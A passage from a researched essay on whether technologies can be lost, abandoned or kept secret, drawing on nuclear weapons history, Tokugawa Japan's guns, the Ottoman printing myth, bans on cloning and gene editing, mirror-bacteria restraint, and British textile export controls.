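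These dates are weaker evidence than they look. Every country in the table had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which took far more money and labour than designing the weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that nobody knows how long the design would have taken if the material had been available from the start. The countries also differed in wealth and urgency, and the Soviet Union had just been through a devastating war. The first foreign tests all seem to have succeeded, which is hard to explain if the skill was as local as the theory implies. Three of the four countries that went on to build hydrogen bombs also made that step faster than the United States had, so tacit knowledge probably mattered less for the hydrogen bomb.

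A case inside the United States avoids some of these problems. When the government set up Livermore in 1952, its staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written and could use American stocks of nuclear material. Their first two tests, in 1953, failed, and they did not succeed until 1955. Dennis uses the episode to show how hard the task was even for well-trained people with access to classified information. However, Livermore had deliberately tried a design unlike those of Los Alamos, so its failures show that the new staff lacked judgement about new designs, but not whether they could have copied an old one.

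### What an outsider can do with a library

Readers who share the writers' training can fill many of the gaps in a set of instructions, as MacKenzie and Spinardi point out, while others must discover the missing steps or hire somebody who knows them. Published papers were not enough to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, just as they were not enough to build the laser that Collins studied. Dennis recounts that when the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington in the 1930s, he brought in a graduate of Berkeley, where Ernest Lawrence had invented the machine.

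In the 1960s, Livermore tested what capable readers could do without such help. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, named for the unknown next country to build a bomb. The laboratory picked three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about nuclear weapons. It asked them to use only unclassified information to produce a credible design that would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations".

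Two of the three physicists worked on the problem at any one time. They began in 1964 and finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory's experts judged their design credible, but nobody built it. The physicists did not have to produce nuclear material, make parts or assemble anything. When they needed an experiment, they described it on paper and the experts replied with the likely result.

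This is serious evidence against part of the uninvention argument. A designer may need ten years to master sophisticated modern weapons, but three beginners with good general training produced a credible basic design much faster. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. But the experiment left out the practical work, where the Soviet and British teams had most of their difficulties. People with years of experience also gave the physicists dependable results for their simulated experiments, whereas a real newcomer would have had to run those experiments and work out what had gone wrong.

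Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with stolen nuclear material could make a crude weapon. Edward Teller dismissed the idea, and nobody is known to have tried it. Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious assessment, in which he still considered such a weapon possible but gave more weight to the range of skills the group would need.

### Losing a skill and getting it back

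The United States lost the ability to make a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that it had used in some nuclear warheads of the 1970s and 1980s, and had to relearn it. The government discovered the loss when it came to refurbish those warheads. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The GAO put the extra cost at $69 million and the delay to the refurbishment at a year or more.

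The agency did learn to make Fogbank again. *We rarely lose technology* treats this as uncertain because so much about the material is secret, but *Technically Lost* counts it as recovered, which agrees with the GAO's account. Fogbank partly supports MacKenzie and Spinardi, since within about two decades an organisation lost a skill it still wanted. However, the agency recovered the skill fairly quickly once the government treated its absence as a problem. It still had experts in neighbouring fields and plenty of money, which might not be true after two generations of disarmament.

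Better records would have helped, but they might not have been enough. When NASA engineers returned in 2013 to the F-1, the engine of the Saturn V moon rocket, they had all the original design documents and still had to re-engineer almost the whole thing. According to *Technically Lost*, workers had built each engine by hand, with quirks that nobody wrote down, and suppliers had stopped making many of the parts. The original designers had tested and modified the engine until it was good enough, without fully understanding some aspects of it, so no document could have explained everything about why it worked.

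Secrecy makes such losses more likely because fewer people learn the skill. McDonald's changed the recipe for its special sauce in 1991, lost track of the original, and had to reconstruct it with one of its suppliers in 2004.

### Biological weapons

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, found that secrecy did similar damage inside biological weapons programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) she compared state programmes, including the Soviet and Iraqi ones, with that of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995. Money, equipment and published science did not give these organisations dependable results. Work with living material varies from one laboratory to another, and people learn it largely by working beside someone experienced.

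The way organisers ran biological weapons programmes often made the weapons harder to develop. They kept teams apart so that no one could reveal too much, but this also kept the teams from learning from each other's mistakes. Aum's leaders valued loyalty over competence, and the sect's attempts to use biological weapons failed. The Soviet Union did build a large programme, but it took many years and an enormous staff. A patient state could therefore overcome barriers that defeated a small group.

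These cases date from the twentieth century. Manufacturers have since built some laboratory skills into equipment, such as the machine that copies DNA, so the barriers are probably lower today. Some barriers remain, because somebody still has to recognise when an experiment has gone wrong and work out why.

### What loss requires

Ritchie places nuclear disarmament on a spectrum according to how hard it would be to reverse. At one end, a state takes its warheads apart but keeps the components, factories and staff, and could rearm quickly. Towards the other end, it also gives up the means of production. He would extend the spectrum to civil reactors and fuel plants, since a state that keeps them will find it easier to rearm. A weapons complex lasts only if people keep funding it, writing the manuals and training recruits. If they stop for long enough, it becomes increasingly difficult to rebuild.

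But Ritchie accepts that no process can guarantee this, because a state determined to rebuild its weapons, whatever the time, difficulty and cost, will probably manage it. He therefore treats a state's intentions as part of the problem, along with its capabilities. Disarmament lasts longer if officials and the public no longer think their country needs nuclear weapons.

An ability can disappear and stay lost only if few people had it to begin with. If thousands of people in different places know how to do something, some of them will probably teach others. The few who have the ability must also stop practising it, and in complex industries it can then be lost quickly. *Technically Lost* estimates that skills and factories can deteriorate within little more than a decade after a production line closes.

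The last condition is that nobody tries very hard to recover the ability. A state may be able to bring about the first two conditions by closing laboratories and reassigning their staff, but it has much less control over what later governments or its rivals will want. The American government wanted Fogbank and paid to recover it. Nobody has made a comparable effort to recover Greek fire, because there are already other ways to burn ships.

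## Have societies given up or banned technologies, and for how long?

People can also stop using a technology they still know how to make, either by choice or because a government forbids it. The best-known example is Japan, whose armies used guns in huge numbers in the sixteenth century and then, according to a popular account, went back to the sword for more than two hundred years.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

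The popular account of Japan giving up guns comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon copied and improved them. One improvement, mentioned in the Kirkus review of Perrin's book, was a waterproof cover that let soldiers fire in the rain. Perrin thought that the Japanese turned away from guns after 1637, when their last big rebellion for two centuries broke out. In his account, the shogunate (the military government that the Tokugawa family led from 1603) took control of gunmaking and then ordered fewer and fewer guns. The warrior class welcomed this, partly because a farmer with a gun could kill a trained swordsman. Perrin did not claim that any ruler had banned guns outright.

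Perrin took the story as proof that people can control technology. The reviewer in *a giant step back* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1979) enjoyed the book but doubted that an oddity from a peaceful, feudal and closed country could prove such a broad claim.

Japanese historians object, more basically, that the Japanese kept their guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, summarises their findings. In 1687 the peasants of one lord's territory, Matsumoto, had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the villages had 586 by 1836. The whole country may have had 150,000 to 200,000 guns. Peasants used them mostly to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops. An edict of 1588 had required peasants to hand over their weapons, including guns, but officials enforced it mainly against swords, because the right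 to carry a sword marked a man as a warrior.

Perrin was right that gunmaking declined. From 1607 the shogunate tried to concentrate it in the town of Nagahama, where smiths had to report to the capital, Edo, before they sold anything. Officials later paid these smiths a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they would not need to sell in secret. At Sakai, another centre, output fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to 500 or fewer a year by about 1700. The Japanese knew of the flintlock, a more advanced gun, from 1643 but never adopted it. They kept guns but stopped fighting wars with them and competing to make better ones.

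Unusual political conditions made this possible. The Tokugawa had defeated their last serious domestic rivals by 1615 and faced no foreign enemy. They made the regional lords spend long periods in Edo and leave their families there as hostages. An order of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water. Enomoto also describes an informal bargain in which lords did not fire on protesting peasants, and the protesters fired guns only as signals. Villages checked who could be trusted with a gun, and one refused to renew a man's permission because it thought him selfish.

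Some people evaded the controls, even though guards at checkpoints searched Edo-bound travellers for guns and, from 1687, a commissioner looked for unregistered guns in the surrounding region. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn from the shogunate's gunsmiths and then set up a hidden gun works. Villagers who found the licensing system too slow bought illegal guns. In the nineteenth century, officials often registered these instead of punishing the owners.

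The arrangement collapsed when Japan faced a foreign rival. After American warships arrived in 1853 and forced the country open, the shogunate and the lords hurried to buy modern weapons. Romanchev (2024) notes that they used these weapons in a civil war rather than against foreigners. The shogunate fell in 1868.

A real disarmament of Japanese civilians came much later. Enomoto traces the strict modern gun law to the American occupation. Police and soldiers searched homes, and by March 1946 the authorities had confiscated about 396,000 rifles and 384,000 hunting rifles. The ban, which exempts licensed hunters, has lasted about eighty years.

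### Did the Ottoman sultans ban printing?

Nobody has found the two decrees behind another familiar example, the Ottoman sultans' supposed ban on printing for more than two centuries. Bayezid II is said to have forbidden printing on pain of death in the 1480s, and Selim I to have renewed the ban in 1515. The historian Kathryn Schwartz examined the evidence in 2017 and traced the story to European writers, notably the French traveller André Thevet, who published his version in 1584.

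The surviving documents fit poorly with a general ban on printing. Jewish printers were producing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek printers followed. In 1588 Murad III issued an order protecting European merchants who sold printed books in Arabic and other languages in his empire. In 1727 Ahmed III permitted İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert from Hungary, to print books in Turkish on subjects other than religion. This permission could be evidence that printing had been illegal, but early modern printers in Europe often sought a ruler's permission too, because it protected them from rivals and from trouble with the clergy.

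Muslims in the Ottoman Empire printed almost nothing in Arabic script before 1729, so there was certainly a long delay. Müteferrika then published only seventeen works before he died in the 1740s, and his press mostly stood idle for decades afterwards. If a ban had been holding back eager readers, we would expect printing to surge once the sultan lifted it. Readers could already buy handwritten books through a well-established trade, and many may have preferred them. Some economists still think that rulers held printing back to protect the religious authorities who gave them legitimacy. They may be right, but the rulers would have had to rely on pressure and custom, since the evidence for a law is so thin.

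### Why people resist a useful invention

Scribes are often blamed for the Ottoman delay. In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (1996) argues that such groups usually act rationally when they resist a new technology. Suppose a new loom saves each of 1,000 buyers £5 a year and costs each of 20 weavers £100. Society gains £3,000, but each weaver has twenty times as much at stake as each buyer. The buyers could compensate the weavers, but Mokyr thinks this rarely happens directly, because it is hard to identify the losers and measure their losses.

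The weavers can't stop the loom in the market, because refusing to buy something doesn't prevent anyone else from buying it. They therefore try to move the decision elsewhere. Mokyr writes society's decision rule as

*G* = *αG*<sub>M</sub> + *βG*<sub>D</sub> + (1 − *α* − *β*)*G*<sub>V</sub>

where *G*<sub>M</sub> is the market's verdict, *G*<sub>D</sub> is that of some authority, such as a court, a dictator or a panel of experts, and *G*<sub>V</sub> is the result of a vote. The weights *α* and *β* can be read as the shares of decisions that fall to the market and to the authority. Those who expect to lose from an invention try to reduce *α*, and then lobby whoever decides instead.

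Mokyr concludes that change has been slow for most of history and that the rapid progress of modern times is the exception. But he expects innovation to come quickly once resistance breaks down.

### Three ways to count

Kevin Kelly reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, he writes that societies adopt new technologies by default. He looked for every large-scale, official ban on a technology by a nation, culture or religious group in the past thousand years, and found about forty. The longest included China's three-century ban on ocean-going ships and a two-century ban on silk reeling in Italy. Most were much shorter, and bans became shorter over time. He bases his view that bans only postpone technologies on this survey.

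Bans seem to have become shorter partly because Kelly's chart includes only bans that have ended. A ban that began recently can appear on it only if it was short. To illustrate the size of this effect, suppose that bans had always lasted fifty years on average, with the same chance of ending in any year, and that somebody drew the chart in 2010.

| Year the ban began | Share still in force in 2010, and so left out | Average length of those on the chart |
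|---|---|---|
| 1510 | Almost none | 50 years |
| 1910 | 14% | 34 years |
| 1990 | 67% | 9 years |

The chart would show bans getting much shorter even though nothing had changed. Kelly may still be right that bans are getting shorter, since technologies go out of date faster than they used to, but this chart can't establish it. The small number of bans also doesn't show that bans fail, because governments may seldom have tried them. Kelly says it is much harder to tell whether bans worked while they were in force.

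Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, looked for technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. He has listed about 160 candidate cases, many of which need more investigation. Examples in his *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He also counts the nuclear weapons programmes that states dropped, which were most of the 31 to 38 they considered or began. He thinks the true number of cases is higher, because historians forget weapons that never got past the design stage.

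Maas looked for cases of restraint, so his list can't show how common restraint is. He defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology, but some of his cases don't fit that definition. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody thought of it, and people in England avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Some of his cases also need correcting. He lists a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, but Kelly says it lasted a century, and the historians Enomoto cites deny that there was any such ban.

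AI Impacts, a research group, collected a narrower set that it calls "resisted technological temptations". These are technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue but existing institutions held back. Its *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* describes pauses that mostly lasted about fifty years. Examples include nuclear power in the United States, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

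This list is the most useful of the three for judging whether societies can refrain from using a technology despite a strong incentive, because AI Impacts chose cases where the incentive was strong. But AI Impacts also looked for successes, and it has to judge how strong each incentive was. It marks some further entries, such as Excalibur, an American plan for a missile-defence laser, as plausible cases that it has not investigated.

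Americans gave up most of the planned growth of nuclear power but kept what they had built, so the case is weaker than AI Impacts first makes it sound. In 1973 the government expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. AI Impacts says that somebody in 1978 would have been surprised to hear that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. It admits in a note that this isn't quite fair, because the period runs from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another. Builders finished many plants in between. Regulators could block a plant by withholding a licence, so inspectors didn't have to catch anyone building one in secret.

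### Three modern attempts

Some recent cases have clearer records, although the latest has barely begun.

| Technology | Start of restraint | What people gave up | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1969 in the United States; treaty in force from 1975 | States promised to give up developing, making and stockpiling them | A huge Soviet programme, among others |
| Human reproductive cloning | Late 1990s | Doctors and scientists gave up attempts to produce a cloned child | No verified birth |
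| Heritable gene editing | National bans, mostly from the 1990s onwards | Doctors and scientists gave up pregnancies from edited embryos | Three children in China |
| Mirror-image bacteria | December 2024 | Some scientists gave up plans to create them | None known by the end of 2025 |

**Biological weapons.** President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the army had destroyed its stocks by 1973. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it, helped to administer it, and soon afterwards expanded its own programme under a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspectors. A state that suspected another of breaking it could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

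In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists found this believable. The full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became known only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. Russia never let foreign inspectors into its main military laboratories, and the American government still accuses it of having an offensive programme. Nobody penalised the Soviet Union under the Biological Weapons Convention.

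The same treaty therefore accompanied both a lasting American withdrawal and one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. It can't have caused the American decision, which came first, but it did help to make these weapons disreputable. AI Impacts points out that no country now openly admits to having such a programme, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy makes the weapons harder to develop.

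After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries banned human cloning. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005, by 84 votes to 34. The United States still has no federal law that forbids it. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby but offered no proof, and nobody has verified the birth of a cloned human since.

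Companies now clone dogs, cats and horses for paying customers, so the basic method is well known. Human cloning would still be very risky. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. They had transferred 79 embryos made from one type of cell into surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. Few people have a strong reason to want a cloned child, and any doctor who tried to produce one would probably cause many miscarriages or sick infants first. The absence of human clones is therefore weak evidence that bans can hold back something people badly want.

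Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way the resulting child can pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born the following year. Chinese guidelines already prohibited such procedures, and several scientists abroad had known something of his plans but hadn't alerted the public. A journalist uncovered the project through an entry in a clinical trial register, but only after the twins had been born.

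A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, though a few allowed exceptions. The punishment and the public anger probably deterred others, since no further births have come to light. But interest has revived, and in 2025 a new American company, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

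**Mirror-image bacteria.** Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA is right-handed. A mirror-image bacterium would have these reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. They asked researchers not to create one and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror-image cell and had stopped.

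The scientists behind the proposal thought that nobody could make a mirror cell for at least ten years. Supporters discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, but by the end of that year no international treaty dealt specifically with mirror life. The main disagreement was over how far research should go. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, and the scientists who made the proposal wanted that work to continue. But a mirror-image ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would make such drugs cheaper and would also be a step towards a living mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued against stopping the molecular research.

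If the call succeeds, it will stop a technology before anyone has it. AI Impacts argues that this is much easier than stopping its spread afterwards, when others have a working example to copy. So far only a few laboratories have the skills to make much progress, and most depend on public money. It is too early to say whether the restraint will last once the work becomes cheaper.

### Do people give up only what they didn't want?

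One could accept these cases and still object that people give up a technology only when it is useless, unwanted or too expensive. Generals disliked biological weapons because they are slow and hard to aim. Nuclear-powered aircraft were heavy and dangerous. Electric and petrol cars had similar shares of the American market in the early 1900s, and Maas attributes the decline of electric cars to drivers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. But drivers also had a practical reason to choose petrol cars, which could go much further without stopping.

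The objection is hard to test if the only evidence that nobody wanted a technology is that they gave it up. Maas complains that people often reason this way and assume that a state would have raced to build a weapon if it had thought the weapon would work. Other people's behaviour would be better evidence. The Soviet government ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme while the United States did without such weapons. The lord of Sendai took a considerable risk to make guns. France got most of its electricity from nuclear power while American utilities were cancelling reactors.

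High costs are also partly a result of restraint. AI Impacts blames American regulators for making new reactors uneconomical, though slower growth in electricity demand and poor construction management also contributed. If rules made a technology expensive, its high cost isn't evidence that the rules were unnecessary.

However, nearly all those who held back had another way to get most of what they wanted. The United States kept its nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones. American utilities could burn coal and gas. Most couples who fear passing on a genetic disease can test their embryos and choose a healthy one instead of editing one. Mokyr notes that many opponents of a new technique want a different new technique, not a return to the old one. The objection is therefore more defensible as a claim that restraint tends to last when people have a tolerable substitute.

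Challenge trials are a partial exception, because nothing else tests a vaccine quite as quickly. AI Impacts says that regulation has made them almost non-existent, though British researchers ran one for COVID-19 in 2021. Many people might benefit from a faster vaccine, but most don't know they are among them, so they don't lobby for one. A regulator is far more likely to face blame for a volunteer who dies in a trial than for the people who die waiting for a vaccine.

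Maas thinks restraint will be harder for AI than for many of his cases. A nuclear-powered aircraft would have earned nothing until it flew, so a government could cancel the project before it had any customers, but AI companies can sell each improvement as they make it.

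## Have states managed to keep discoveries from other countries?

A state that wants to keep a technology may try to stop other countries from getting it. Britain tried this with textile machinery for more than a century, and the United States has tried it with nuclear weapons and encryption. In 2011, American advisers also had to decide how much about two influenza experiments should be published.

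### Britain's textile machines

Parliament banned the export of stocking-knitting frames in the 1690s. An act of 1719 (some lists date it 1718) made it a crime to persuade a skilled worker in wool, metal or clockmaking to move abroad. The recruiter faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. If a worker already practising his trade abroad ignored an official warning to come home within six months, he forfeited his property in Britain and could no longer inherit any. About thirty years later Parliament raised the recruiter's penalty to £500 and a year in prison for each worker recruited. It also banned the export of tools for making woollen and silk cloth, and anyone who sued an offender could keep half of the fine.

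The government reprinted these penalties in its official newspaper, The Gazette, in April 1814. The full notice, transcribed in Luddite Bicentenary's *12th April 1814* (2014), also describes later acts that covered machinery for cotton, iron and steel, including models and plans. According to the notice, several workers had gone abroad to practise their trades, so nearly a century of such laws had not stopped them.

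Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that French manufacturers or their agents visited English workshops and offered the workers high wages, according to *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973). Once the workers reached France, employers used contracts, debts and a passport system to keep them there. One estimate is that up to 1,400 British artisans were in France by 1824.

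The best-known emigrant is Samuel Slater, who had learned in a Derbyshire mill how to run Richard Arkwright's water frame, a water-powered spinning machine. The National Park Service's *Samuel Slater* says he left in 1789 disguised as a farmer. He had read in a newspaper that Pennsylvania was paying for such skills, according to Jeremy. Slater carried the design in his head, so customs officers had nothing to find. In December 1789 he wrote to Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant whose firm had failed to start a mill. Brown replied that he was "destitute of a person acquainted with water-frame spinning". Housman, in *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System*, dates the first yarn from Slater's machines to 20 December 1790.

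A machine could be useless without someone like Slater who knew how to build it. Someone shipped a spinning mule to Philadelphia in 1783, but Joseph Hague, who had built the first known spinning jenny there, a simpler machine, could not assemble it. In the 1820s British engineers and manufacturers still disagreed about what foreigners needed to copy a machine. Henry Maudslay, a leading London toolmaker, thought the French could copy the latest machines from drawings in encyclopaedias, while manufacturers from Manchester and elsewhere thought they would need a full-sized machine. Jeremy suspects that Maudslay overestimated foreign workshops because he judged them by his own, which had precision tools that theirs lacked.

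Customs officers foiled some smuggling attempts. In 1787 they stopped the American Tench Coxe from smuggling out designs for the water frame, but he obtained models by another route within a year. Some emigrants lied under oath. Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools, excused himself to the American customs officers by saying that the man who imposes an oath is the one who makes it. *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy's 1977 study of the Board of Trade's records, concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about that study, mentions that smugglers could buy insurance against discovery.

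Historians are less sure how much the laws delayed the spread of technology. Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Industrial Revolution in the United States*, calls them "largely ineffective" and says most new British technologies were in use overseas within ten years. His five examples took 3, 4, 9, 10 and 20 years. Clark (2002), in *The Spread of the Industrial Revolution, 1860-2000*, says nobody knows how much the laws slowed the spread. His dates for the first recorded use of each machine give the following delays.

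| Machine | First use in Britain | Years to reach France | Years to reach Germany | Years to reach the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | 1768 | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| Water frame | 1769 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Spinning mule | 1779 | 21 | 20 | 10 |
| Power loom | 1800 | No date found | 42 | 11 |
| Watt's steam engine | 1775 | 3 | 16 | 28 |
| Steam railway | 1825 | 7 | 10 | 5 |

The last two rows allow a rough comparison, because British firms sold steam engines and locomotives to foreign customers. Watt's engine still took 28 years to reach the United States, four times as long as the jenny, which Britain was trying to keep at home. Americans had little use for the engine in factories because they had plenty of rivers to power them. Even in 1820, waterwheels probably outnumbered steam engines in American industry by about 100 to 1. A delay that seems to have been caused by a ban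 may therefore have had more to do with low demand.

Getting the machine also did not quickly give the United States a large cotton industry, and Britain kept its lead for decades after losing the secret. In 1800 the United States had about 2,000 cotton spindles and Britain had 3.3 million. British mills were larger and paid less for labour and capital, so they could undersell American ones even after shipping the cloth across the Atlantic. American spinning and weaving grew quickly only after December 1807, when Congress removed the competition by banning trade with Britain and France.

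Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but kept controls on machinery exports until 1843, so in the years between, a mechanic could legally go abroad and build a machine that he might not have been allowed to take with him. After the repeal, some British machine makers exported half or more of their output and supplied skilled workers to train the buyers' staff. Industry still spread unevenly. India had spinning mules by 1817 and a railway by 1853, but in 1931 fewer than 1% of its workers had jobs in modern factories.

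### The attempt to keep quiet about fission

In the British case, the government wanted secrecy but the workers did not. With nuclear fission, a scientist asked for secrecy before any government had shown much interest.

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, published evidence in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, who had thought of the chain reaction six years earlier, saw at once that the next question was whether each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split more than one other. If it did, the reaction could sustain itself. Szilard, then in New York, feared that Germany would build a bomb. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same question, and suggested that they might keep the answer to themselves.

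Joliot's team published in March that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and his friends then tried to persuade more physicists to withhold their results. Several American physicists agreed to hold back their papers, and British colleagues were willing to help. Joliot refused in a telegram in early April. His team doubted that every laboratory would stay quiet, and American newspapers had already reported related work. The team would also have risked losing credit for its discovery. The Americans then released their own papers.

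Later that month the Paris team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. The estimate was too high but encouraging. Within days, two groups of German scientists had written to their government about the possible uses of uranium. German physicists could have measured the number themselves, so keeping it secret would probably have delayed them by months rather than years. Szilard's plan had needed everybody's agreement, so Joliot's laboratory was able to end it alone.

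War made it easier for scientists to agree to withhold their results. Joliot's team stopped publishing in the autumn of 1939 and left a sealed account of its work with the French Academy of Sciences. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit organised a system in which journal editors sent papers on fission to a committee, and authors agreed to delay those that might help an enemy. Scientists submitted papers on plutonium in 1941 but did not publish them until 1946.

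This silence may have hindered the German nuclear programme. Enrico Fermi had found that very pure graphite would be suitable for a reactor, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists got a discouraging result from their own graphite and chose heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Fermi's silence mattered, because some German scientists understood that impurities had spoiled the measurement and the programme had many other problems.

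Breit's committee kept fission data out of the journals, but the missing papers hinted at a bomb project. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who was serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to a discovery he had helped make in 1940. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. His letter probably was not decisive, though, because Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the British project in 1941.

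### Secrets that are born secret

After the war, the United States wrote nuclear secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category called *restricted data*, which covers all information about making or using nuclear weapons and producing the material for them, unless the government has released it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because, unlike most official secrets, it is secret without an official deciding to classify it. In principle, a private citizen who works out such information independently may have no right to publish it.

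By the time the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted the sharing of nuclear information, Klaus Fuchs and other spies had already passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The act hurt Britain, an American ally, by ending most nuclear cooperation between the two countries until 1958.

General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought that the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August. Spies had saved the Soviet programme a year or two, but this explains only part of the error. Groves had also counted on a shortage of uranium. During the war, the United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's known supplies of good ore, but the Soviet Union found enough in Central Asia and in the parts of Europe that its army occupied.

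The main courtroom test of the secrecy law came thirty years later, in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, had written an article on the principle of the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin. He said he had worked out the principle from unclassified publications, visits and interviews. The government sued to stop the magazine from printing the article, and in March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but feared it could help a country that already had some expertise develop a hydrogen bomb faster.

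The case went badly for the government. Researchers found that a public library at Los Alamos had openly shelved reports that officials now said were secret. By suing, the government had also revealed that Morland was close to the truth. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in its November issue. The case ended before any higher court had ruled on whether the government can own an idea that a citizen has had independently, and the question is still open.

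Morland wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons but did not stop anybody from getting the weapons. He was right that the idea behind the hydrogen bomb was no longer secret. However, nobody has shown that his article helped any country build one, which suggests that not knowing the idea had not been the main obstacle.

### From knowledge to material

Some American officials had drawn this conclusion in 1946. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the government that it could not rely on secrecy for long and that an international authority should own or manage the dangerous stages of production. The Soviet Union rejected a version of the plan, but later controls used much of the plan's reasoning.

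Nuclear bombs and nuclear power stations rely on much of the same physics, and from 1953 the United States taught other countries the physics of power stations through its Atoms for Peace programme. Governments could hardly keep nuclear physics secret while training foreign nuclear engineers. *Fissile material*, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs, was a more promising target for control. Uranium ore is fairly common, but turning it into bomb material takes expensive plants and specialised equipment. Inspectors can also weigh, seal and film material and compare it with the owner's records, which they cannot do with knowledge.

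The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections. India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on rules for selling nuclear equipment.

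Controls on nuclear weapons technology have failed several times. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch company in the 1970s and took home designs for enrichment centrifuges. He also knew who supplied the parts, and his network later sold equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iraq hid a nuclear programme at some sites while inspectors visited others. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. But controls and the remaining technical difficulties can still slow a country down. Libya spent heavily on Khan's equipment, yet many of the parts were still in their crates when it gave up its programme in 2003.

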